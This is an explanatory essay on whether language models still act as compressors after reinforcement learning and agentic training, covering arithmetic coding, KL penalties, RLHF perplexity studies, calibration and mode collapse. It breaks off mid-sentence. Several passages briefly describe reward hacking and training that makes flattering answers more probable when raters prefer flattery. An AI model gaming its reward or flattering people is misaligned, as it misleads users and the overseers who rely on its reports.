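# Does the Compression View of Language Models Still Hold After Reinforcement Learning and Agentic Training?

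## What does it mean to call a language model a compressor?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Information theory links this kind of prediction to lossless compression, which means storing a file in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. A good predictor can be turned into a good compressor with little extra work, which is why many researchers describe language models as compressors of text.

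Most language models that companies deploy, however, have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn reward, for instance by pleasing human raters or passing a program's tests. These models increasingly work as agents that search, run code and act over many steps. It is an open question how much of the compression view still holds after these changes, and whether an observer can learn anything about an agent's goals, deception or pursuit of power from code length, likelihood and related quantities.

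### From probabilities to bits

The compression view starts with the *base model*, which has been pretrained on next-token prediction but not trained further. If a model gives an outcome probability p, the outcome's *code length* under that model is −log2 p bits, so less likely outcomes have longer codes. A probability of 1/2 gives a code length of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1000 gives about 10 bits. A document's code length is the sum of its tokens' code lengths, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply.

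These lengths are rarely whole numbers, and no codeword can contain 0.4 of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, avoids this problem by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The coder splits the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, splits that piece in the same way using the model's next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the message ends. Then it writes a binary number that identifies the final piece.

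Take a toy language with three tokens, A, B and C, and a model that gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every step. (A real model would revise the probabilities after each token.) The message ABAC goes like this:

| Token | Probability | Code length | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 to 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
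| C | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

The last interval is 1/64 wide, and six binary digits, 010011, identify it. A code that used the same whole number of bits for every token would need eight. To decode the message, the receiver reads the digits as the number 0.296875 and uses the model to reconstruct the intervals. The number lies in A's half of the interval, so the first token is A. Within that half, it lies in B's portion, so the second token is B. The receiver repeats this step until the last token. This requires an identical copy of the model.

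The toy example needs no rounding because every probability is a power of one half. With other probabilities, rounding makes the code slightly longer. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI", which its example model narrows to the interval from 0.322 to 0.341. An interval that wide corresponds to 5.7 bits, and the finished codeword has 7, compared with the 32 bits that four letters take up in ordinary storage.

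*Log-loss*, also called cross-entropy, is the average code length per token on a given text, and it is the quantity that pretraining minimises. It has two parts. The entropy of the source, H(P), is what even a perfect predictor would pay, because some of what comes next is unpredictable; Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better on average. The rest is the *KL divergence*, KL(P||Q), the extra code length one pays on average for coding data from P with a model Q:

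log-loss = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

If the toy language produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its entropy is 1.5 bits per token. A mistaken model that put the probabilities at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would need 1.75 bits per token, and the extra 0.25 is the KL divergence. *Perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the log-loss, expresses the loss as an effective number of equally likely next tokens. It is 2.83 for the correct model and 3.36 for the mistaken one. Pretraining cannot change the entropy of human text, so it can shorten the code only by shrinking the divergence.

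KL divergence is not symmetric, which matters a good deal once reinforcement learning is involved. If a second model always outputs A, encoding its output with the first model's code takes 1 bit per token. Its own code would take 0 bits, so the divergence in that direction is 1 bit per token. In the other direction, the second model's code is used to encode the first model's output, which includes B and C. The second model gives B and C a probability of zero, so their code lengths are infinite, and so is the divergence.

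### How exact is the equivalence?

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that arithmetic coding with a model M encodes a whole document from a source D in at most H(D) + KL(D||M) + 2 bits on average. The 2 bits cover rounding and apply once per document rather than once per token, so they add little to the length of anything longer than a few words.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is less straightforward. In principle, one gives each message the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits. Delétang and colleagues did roughly this with the file compressor gzip. They measured how much each possible next byte lengthened the compressed file and converted the differences into probabilities. Text sampled this way was mostly garbled. Mazor and colleagues offer an explanation besides gzip's crudeness. They prove that the conversion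 works without loss for compressors that keep codewords in the same order as the messages, as arithmetic coding does. If one-way functions exist, however, it does not work for all compressors. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Under that assumption, there is a source that some fast compressor codes perfectly, but on which every fast predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the message.

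A base model can still be described as a compressor, because that description requires only that a predictor can be turned into a code. But data may have a short code even if no one can predict it.

### Chinchilla as a compressor

The modern case for the view rests largely on experiments by Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They combined Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. Although Chinchilla was trained on text, it compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%, according to the paper's abstract. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The paper's table of results lists somewhat weaker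 figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, which are still better than those for PNG and FLAC.

| Compressed size as % of raw size | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 | 14,101 |

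On Wikipedia text, 8.3% is about two thirds of a bit per character. The small model does well on the kind of text it was trained on but more than doubles the size of anything else. The authors attribute Chinchilla's ability to handle images to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of a file from the part it has already seen, with no change to its weights. As expected, random bytes do not shrink.

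The headline compression figures leave out the size of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and a receiver needs those weights to decode the file. With the weights included, the compressed file is about 140 times the size of the original. *Language Modeling Is Compression* estimates that a model this large reduces the total size only when the data runs to terabytes or more. Prequential (or online) coding avoids sending the weights by having sender and receiver each train the same network from the same starting point as the data arrive. But the usual log-loss doesn't count the model's size, so a model that compresses text well by this measure predicts text well but isn't necessarily a short summary of anything.

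### Shortest programs

A different theory of information does count the program. The *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A statistical coder would treat a million digits of pi as random and use about 3.3 bits for each, yet a program of a few lines generates them all. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the mathematics, explain that Shannon's theory measures an outcome against a probability distribution, while Kolmogorov's measures an individual string without needing a distribution. But no algorithm can compute description length in general. Finding a short program shows that the description length is at most that program's length, but a failed search doesn't rule out a shorter one.

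Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, connects the two ideas. It predicts with a weighted mixture of every predictor that can be written as a program, where a program of n bits starts with weight 2 to the power of minus n. Simple hypotheses therefore start with more weight, and programs that predict well gain weight as data arrive. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, the mixture's total code length exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, regardless of the sequence's length. Nobody can run this predictor, for the same reason that nobody can compute description length. It serves as an ideal in which optimal prediction and optimal compression coincide, with the length of the hypothesis counted in the total.

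### Training on reward

A base model continues text, which is not quite what most users want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the methods that follow pretraining, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was also trained with those later methods, answers in two sentences and stops. The base model's rambling output may well be the better prediction of what some web page would contain.

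The first of those later stages is usually instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good responses. This is still compression, because it uses the same log-loss as before on narrower data. *Reward training*, meaning any use of reinforcement learning in these later stages, replaces that objective. The model becomes a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs from which it acts, and is trained to raise the average reward of its own outputs rather than to predict a given text.

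The basic method is the policy gradient. In its simplest version, called REINFORCE, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe along with its successors, the policy produces several responses to a prompt and each gets a score. Training then changes the weights in the direction

average of (reward − baseline) × gradient of log-probability of the response

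where the baseline is a typical score that serves to reduce noise. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and one is right, for a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. With the average, 0.25, as the baseline, the right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. In the language of codes, the update shortens the code for the right answer and lengthens it for the wrong ones. Pretraining also works by raising log-probabilities, but it does so for text that people wrote and gives every token the same positive weight. The quantity is the same in both kinds of training and only the purpose has changed, which is part of why the compression view remains tempting.

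Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy is trained using the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) defines it, the score comes from an objective verifier such as an answer checker, a set of rules or executable tests. Either kind of reward can be an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and training may then lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy gets a high measured reward in a way they did not intend.

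A common safeguard is the *KL penalty*. Instead of reward alone, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy||reference)

where the reference is a fixed model and β sets the strength of the charge. Read as a statement about codes, the penalty charges the policy for the extra bits it takes to write the policy's outputs in the reference model's code. This is the opposite direction from pretraining, which averages over human text. A policy that always said A would pay 1 bit per token under this penalty, and the infinite cost of using it to code ordinary text would not enter the sum. The reference, moreover, is normally the model from which reward training started, and that has often been through instruction tuning already, so it need not be the base model. And some developers do without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human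 Feedback* (2026) lists the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models among those that have omitted it.

In classic RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one response. For agents, Zhang and colleagues describe a loop in which the model sees only part of the state of its environment, writes text or calls a tool, receives a new observation, and gets a reward for finishing the task and sometimes for progress along the way. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure game. The agent writes "go south", and the game returns a message that the agent is standing in front of a garden, along with a reward for that turn. The full record of observations, reasoning and actions on one task is called a *trajectory*, and it includes a good deal of text that the model did not write.

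Reward training has also grown. In Lambert's account, the last stage of Tülu 3 was a small reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) until its results stopped improving. Several developers of recent models with agentic skills train several specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then merge them into one. This growth makes it harder to treat reward training as a minor adjustment to a text predictor.

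### Three claims under one name

"Language models are compressors" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets taken as evidence for another.

One meaning is that the model can encode text efficiently, as measured by its log-loss on ordinary writing. This is nearly true by definition for a base model, since pretraining minimises log-loss, and the only open question is how low the loss goes. Reward training doesn't directly optimise for log-loss on ordinary writing, and in practice it tends to raise it.

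Another view is that the trained model, or policy, is a small edit of such a code, namely the base model. "Small" can mean that the base model's code needs few extra bits to encode the policy's outputs, or that it takes few bits to specify what training changed, and one does not guarantee the other. The KL penalty, where developers use it, pushes towards smallness in the first sense.

The most ambitious claim is that behaviour has a short description. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat whose policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. That rule describes everything the thermostat does, even though it predicts no text. If "it is trying to win the game" explains an agent's moves more briefly than a list of its habits would, then the goal compresses the behaviour. This version bears most directly on goals and deception, but it is the hardest to test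 because it concerns description length, which no one can compute in general. Mazor and colleagues' result also suggests that even a compact encoding of what an agent has done might not help predict what it does next.

The toy policy that always outputs A shows that the three can differ widely. Two words, "always A", describe its behaviour completely. It is 1 bit per token away from the model it started as, which may or may not count as a small edit. It is useless as a code for the original language, because encoding the first B would take infinitely many bits.

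## Do models predict text worse after reward training?

Chat models trained with human feedback predict ordinary text worse than the base models they started from, even when the text is a conversation. It is less clear how much of the decline comes from reward training and how much from the instruction tuning that precedes it. There is little direct evidence on whether models trained with verifiable rewards also predict text worse.

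The training objectives give some reason to expect models to predict text worse after reward training. The RLVR formula in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has no log-loss term, so nothing in it keeps the model's predictions of ordinary text from getting worse.

### Why concentration costs bits

Probabilities must sum to one, so a model can shorten the code for some outcomes only by lengthening it for others. If a source produces A and B equally often, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 uses 1 bit per symbol. A model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 uses only 0.15 bits for each A but 3.32 bits for each B, which averages about 1.74 bits. If the source instead produces A nine times in ten, the second model averages 0.47 bits per symbol, while the first still uses 1. Concentrating probability on some outcomes therefore lengthens the code only for text that doesn't match those outcomes.

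Reward training encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answer with the highest average reward. Suppose the right answer to some type of question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Log-loss is lowest when the model gives A and B exactly those probabilities. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, answering in those proportions earns 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always answering A earns 0.6. The policy with the highest average reward therefore gives B zero probability, which makes its code for B infinitely long.

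A KL penalty discourages such extremes but, as with the earlier policy that always outputs A, it doesn't count the bits needed to encode text other than the policy's own output. With a fair coin as the reference, the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit per symbol.

### Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test. It compared the base model Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, two RLHF models built on it, and the base model OLMo with its own RLHF version. It measured perplexity on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining data (Wikipedia, the web crawl C4 and scientific preprints), and two held news stories and preprints published after the models were released. One contained instructions with responses, and three contained conversations with chat assistants, including data that Anthropic collected to train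 helpful and harmless assistants.

The RLHF versions consistently had higher perplexity than their base models on both web text and chat data. This is unsurprising on web text, since RLHF trains a model towards a particular kind of response. The chat result is more informative because it means that even in conversations, the models were doing something other than predicting what people and assistants typically write.

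To test whether the RLHF models' skill at predicting text was only dormant, Li and colleagues trained both the base and RLHF models further on text from each collection, using ordinary next-token prediction. After equal training, the RLHF models still predicted the text worse. The base models had also improved, however, so the RLHF models may have recovered to their base models' original level.

The RLHF models may also still rank the candidate tokens correctly but be too confident about the first. In that case, flattening the probabilities could repair the code without retraining. The Shannon game tests for this by ignoring probabilities and counting how many guesses a model needs to reach the right word when it works down its own ranking. Li and colleagues played it on LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the task is to supply the last word.

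| Llama 2 model | Exact match (%) | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4 | 7.6 |
| 7B RLHF | 56.7 | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6 | 6.2 |
| 70B RLHF | 66.5 | 8.6 |

The RLHF models needed 31% more guesses at the smaller size and 40% more at the larger one. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss, because flattening the probabilities cannot change their order. The 70B model's exact-match score barely fell, which suggests that most of the damage is further down the ranking.

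Confidence also depended heavily on who wrote the text. On its own output, an RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models stayed well below 0.7. On human text the difference was much smaller. Measured by the number of tokens with a probability above one in 100 million, the RLHF models' predictions were slightly more spread out than the base models'. The coin example therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. An RLHF model concentrates its probability on a few tokens when it continues its own answer, but on other people's text it also ranks the candidate tokens less well. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related pattern in an instruct model, whose output entropy was higher in every domain when the start of its answer conflicted with what it would otherwise have written.

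Li and colleagues then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and lined them up with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The RLHF responses shared long verbatim passages in the same order, which they call *anchor spans*. For example, nearly all the answers to a question about Python and JavaScript followed the same skeleton. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the RLHF responses to a prompt. Low overall variety doesn't fully explain this, because the base model's responses had no such skeleton even after Li and colleagues restricted its sampling until both models produced a similar share of distinct phrases.

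### Does acting require self-prediction?

Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be fundamental. A prompt rarely determines all of the text that should follow, so a base model gives probability to many possible documents, and one incoherent token can throw off the rest of its output. A system that must write several hundred words towards one goal does better if its later output is predictable from its earlier output.

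They support this with the standard mathematics of planning. If every action led to a random state, planning would be pointless, and an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one with the same options but noisy outcomes. When a model writes text, much of the noise comes from its own sampling, which it can reduce by steering towards passages it can reliably continue, such as anchor spans. A good predictor of human text, by contrast, has to preserve the uncertainty in that text.

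This is a plausible account of why a policy should be predictable while it acts, but it doesn't show that the same network must get worse at predicting other people's writing. A network can respond differently in different contexts, and the RLHF models' confidence did vary with context. Li and colleagues reach that conclusion by assuming that the network has a fixed capacity for which the two skills compete, but they don't test this assumption in their experiments. Reward training can also improve some kinds of prediction. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the accuracy of a model's explicit predictions about its software environment rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also suggest that a system could use a separate predictor when it needs one.

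### Instruction tuning or reward?

*Predicting vs. Acting* compares base models with finished chat models but includes none that stopped after instruction tuning. This is a gap in its design because instruction tuning alone could explain several of the effects. Training on responses in one format should make a model compress web pages less well, and training on many similar answers could teach it stock outlines. The higher perplexity on chat data is harder to attribute to instruction tuning, which minimises log-loss on roughly that kind of data. But a model tuned on polished answers may still predict users' messages badly.

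Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, appears to settle the matter. The paper covers 17 models and concludes that instruction-tuned systems collapse the entropy of language, with no further worsening under RLHF. Its evidence is much weaker than that. Mahapatra counts 24 features of style, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divides each feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human text. This measures style, not entropy. Only four pairs of models allow a comparison before and after tuning:

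| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average rises in three of the four pairs, though none of the changes is statistically significant. The ratios are so noisy that the lack of significance is only weak evidence that tuning has no effect. Most of the OLMo figure comes from headers, which are about 2,100 times as frequent in the tuned model's output as in the sample of OLMo's pretraining data. Headers are about 800 times rarer in that sample than in the baseline sample for most of the other models, so the choice of baseline accounts for much of the ratio.

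The study also can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The two tuned Llama models had been through it, but Mahapatra compares them with their base models, not with versions that had only instruction tuning. The paper's abstract attributes the collapse to instruction-tuned systems, but its conclusion says that alignment training does not cause it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) says that RLHF determines how a model's style changes, based partly on ten essays each from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used about four em dashes in roughly 8,000 words, and the tuned model used none. This comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

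In another experiment, Mahapatra trained four small Pythia models from scratch, three of them with an extra term in the objective that favours spreading probability widely. The strongest setting nearly tripled the share of distinct four-token phrases in the output, from 0.28 to 0.80, but it also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, or from about 5.6 to 9.6 bits per token. Mahapatra considers this setting the best of the four because, he argues, perplexity no longer tracks quality. However, the resulting model compresses text much worse than the other three. Varied output therefore doesn't guarantee that a model predicts text well.

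Better evidence on entropy comes from the *branching factor*, which is the average entropy of a model's own output, expressed as an effective number of plausible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) uses it to compare base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to a later account of this work in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment tuning sharply concentrates probability early in the response. This comparison also combines the effects of instruction tuning and reward training, but measurements taken during reinforcement learning show that reward training alone can concentrate a model's probabilities. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) documents a collapse in entropy under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tests ways to counter it, although the dynamics vary between model families.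 However, the entropy of a model's own output does not measure how many bits the model now needs to encode human text.

### Verifiable rewards and calibration

Few studies seem to have directly measured how well RLVR-trained models predict ordinary text. The nearest substitute is *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which tracks perplexity on 16 sampled solutions per problem during RLVR. The base model's initial solutions, correct or not, became steadily less likely under the trained model. The trained model's solutions, however, stay likely under the base model, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found. This fits the asymmetry of KL divergence. But these results cover only model-written solutions to reasoning problems, and a model could lose some of its old ways of solving equations while still predicting newspaper articles as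 well as before.

Calibration offers an indirect check. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training on log-loss should produce calibration over the meanings of answers if the model can anticipate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The argument covers pretraining and supervised instruction tuning, but not reinforcement learning. Reward can break calibration, as in the question with the 60/40 answer, where a policy that always says A gives 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

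The evidence on chat models broadly fits this pattern. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reviews research, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, that found base models better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that Llama 2 is well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while Llama 2 Chat's answers depend more on the wording. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF can hurt calibration even as accuracy improves. It also notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

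The theory predicts that supervised training on log-loss preserves calibration, so a drop after instruction tuning is hard to reconcile with it. The models may also have had preference training, since researchers often call such models "instruction-tuned." Or the test data may differ from the training data, in which case the theory doesn't predict calibration. Either way, poor calibration on short-answer questions doesn't show that a model needs a longer code for prose, so it can't replace the missing measurements on RLVR.

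### Do aligned models spring back?

Reward training's other effects may be easier to undo than any damage it does to prediction. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligned models are *elastic*, meaning that a little further training moves them back towards the distribution they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats training as one model jointly compressing three datasets: a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set, and a still smaller set that represents later fine-tuning. As the third set grows, compression of the alignment set changes faster than compression of the pretraining set, by a factor on the order of the ratio between their sizes. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, that factor is on the order of 10,000. The researchers compare the datasets to springs in series, with the smaller dataset as the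 softer spring, which stretches more under the same force.

The theorem describes real training only loosely. It assumes the model trains on all three sets together, but developers normally finish pretraining before they begin alignment. It also assumes every dataset gives some weight to every possible text. If the sets shared no text, enlarging the third would add the same number of bits to the ideal joint code for a document from either of the others, and the size advantage would disappear. The definitions are also inconsistent about whether a higher normalised compression rate is better or worse, so the direction of the change is unclear.

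The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models on instructions, questions about common misconceptions, or safe answers. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins of 0.0002 to almost 0.1.

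In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models with the most positive training deteriorated fastest at first and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. In the film-review task, it also appeared when the second stage used DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

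Li and colleagues found that the base model's predictive ability is hard to recover, while Ji and colleagues found that the pretraining distribution comes back readily. These findings may be compatible, because Ji and colleagues did not measure log-loss on pretraining text. They scored the sentiment and safety of outputs, along with how easily one checkpoint learns another's responses. A model can start to give unsafe answers again without regaining the base model's accuracy on Wikipedia. The models' training also differed, since most of Ji and colleagues' models had only a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues studied finished chat models.

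The two findings are compatible if elasticity means that a small amount of training can remove behaviour that alignment added, without fully restoring the base model's predictions. The evidence fits this weaker version. *Predicting vs. Acting* comes closest to testing for full restoration, and its RLHF models still predicted text worse than the base models after further training.

### Compression inside the network

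A higher log-loss shows that a model's output probabilities have become worse, but the network may still hold the information it needs to predict well. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activations instead. It treats training as lossy compression, like MP3 encoding, which discards sounds that people can't hear. This claim differs from the one about arithmetic coding because the original text can't be recovered.

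They estimate two amounts of mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. *Complexity* is the information that activations carry about the input text, and *expressivity* is the information they carry about the text to come. An ideal compressor in this sense keeps only what helps with prediction, so its complexity equals its expressivity. During the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, the activations first gained information about the coming text, then lost information about the input as log-loss levelled off. The 32B model did the same, but the 1B model compressed little in the second phase. Across 47 open models, the ratio of expressivity to complexity correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52.

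Conklin and colleagues measured how much information the activations carry about whether raters preferred or rejected a response. Post-trained Llama and Gemma 3 models consistently carried more of this information than their base models, while earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. Post-training barely changed complexity. The researchers suggest that pretraining produces the broad compression and post-training changes the information it contains.

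If so, much of what base models learn about text may remain in the activations after reward training, even though the output probabilities no longer reflect it. Li and colleagues raised that possibility and could not rule it out. But the estimates of complexity are averaged over all of a network's layers and use at most four tokens of context at a time. Predicting the next sentence of an article often depends on something hundreds of tokens earlier, and a model could lose much of its ability to use such distant context without a visible change in the estimates.

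## Is a reward-trained model still the base model, reweighted?

A model can predict ordinary text worse after reward training and still have a simple relationship to the base model. If training includes a KL penalty and reaches the optimal policy, that policy is exactly the base model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the output's reward. But many developers use a very weak penalty or none, and training can stop far from the optimum, so the formula describes the target of training better than it describes most finished models.

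### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, let base(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an output y. With the base model as the reference, the penalised objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy||base)

Any other reference would take the base model's place throughout. Natural logarithms are convenient here, so the KL divergence comes out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The best policy is

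target(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve for the reward:

reward(y) = β × (ln target(y) − ln base(y) + ln Z)

Then substitute this into the objective. The terms with base(y) cancel, which leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy||target)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the target. In bits, the formula becomes

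new code length = base code length − 1.44 × reward/β + log2 Z

Each unit of reward shortens an output's code by 1.44/β bits. The last term is the same for every output.

Suppose a base model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the reward shortens the third answer's code by 2.89 bits. The normalizing constant Z is 2.28, which lengthens all three codes by 1.19 bits.

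| Answer | Reward | Base probability | Base code length | Optimal probability | New code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.22 | 2.19 bits |
| Second | 0 | 0.30 | 1.74 bits | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |
| Third | 1 | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 0.65 | 0.62 bits |

The third answer's probability rises from 20% to about 65%, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.47 nats, or 0.68 bits. The objective's value is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged base model. Always giving the third answer would score slightly under 0.20, because the KL penalty would cancel most of the reward. The first two answers earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3.

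### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The base model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) is the likelihood. In the example, the third answer starts with odds of 1 to 4. The evidence multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.39, which makes them 7.39 to 4, a probability of about 65%.

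For Korbak and colleagues, the evidence concerns a yes-or-no variable, whether an output is "optimal". With β at 1, they set the probability that an output is optimal to exp(reward). This requires rewards of zero or less, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant from every reward without changing the best policy. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

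A strict rule works similarly. To stop a chatbot from swearing, we can set the probability of every output that contains a swear word to zero and scale up the rest. If a quarter of the base model's outputs contain no swear words, the new distribution has a KL divergence of 2 bits from the base model. Sampling from the base model and discarding any output that contains a swear word produces the same distribution without training.

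However, the mathematics works for any reward, including one unrelated to truth. If raters prefer flattery, training makes flattering answers more probable, exactly as if evidence had confirmed them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking and cite two RLHF studies in which raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

β also plays an odd role if the reward is treated as evidence. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the factor in favour of the third answer from 7.39 to 54.6, which is the same as counting one verdict twice, even though there is no new information about the answer. The Bayesian account is best understood as describing how the probabilities move, and whether they move towards the truth depends on the reward.

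### Collapse without the penalty

As β shrinks, the best policy in the example concentrates on the third answer:

| β | Probability of the third answer | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.68 bits |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.83 bits |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 2.32 bits |
| No penalty | 100% | 2.32 bits |

Korbak and colleagues call the last case *distribution collapse*. As in the earlier question with the 60/40 answer, maximising average reward alone puts all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Distribution collapse differs from reward hacking because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to averaging the reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability so that rare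 successes get more weight.

If several outputs tie for the highest reward, an unpenalised objective does not determine how the policy divides its probability among them. With even a tiny penalty, the best policy keeps them in the base model's proportions. If a checker gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, then as the penalty shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on the solution being correct, which is a much less drastic change than repeating a single answer.

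But small differences in reward can eliminate almost all variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by about 22,000. They also note that if two correct solutions earn the same reward, changing β doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. Their remedy gives extra reward to good outputs that the base model rarely produces.

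*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps nonzero probability at the optimum. This is correct but matters little in practice, because the remaining probability can be too small to detect by sampling. With β at 0.001, an output that earns 1 less reward than the best has its odds relative to the best multiplied by e^−1000.

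### Counting selection in bits

Best-of-n sampling selects for reward without changing the model. The base model produces n outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the base model is at most

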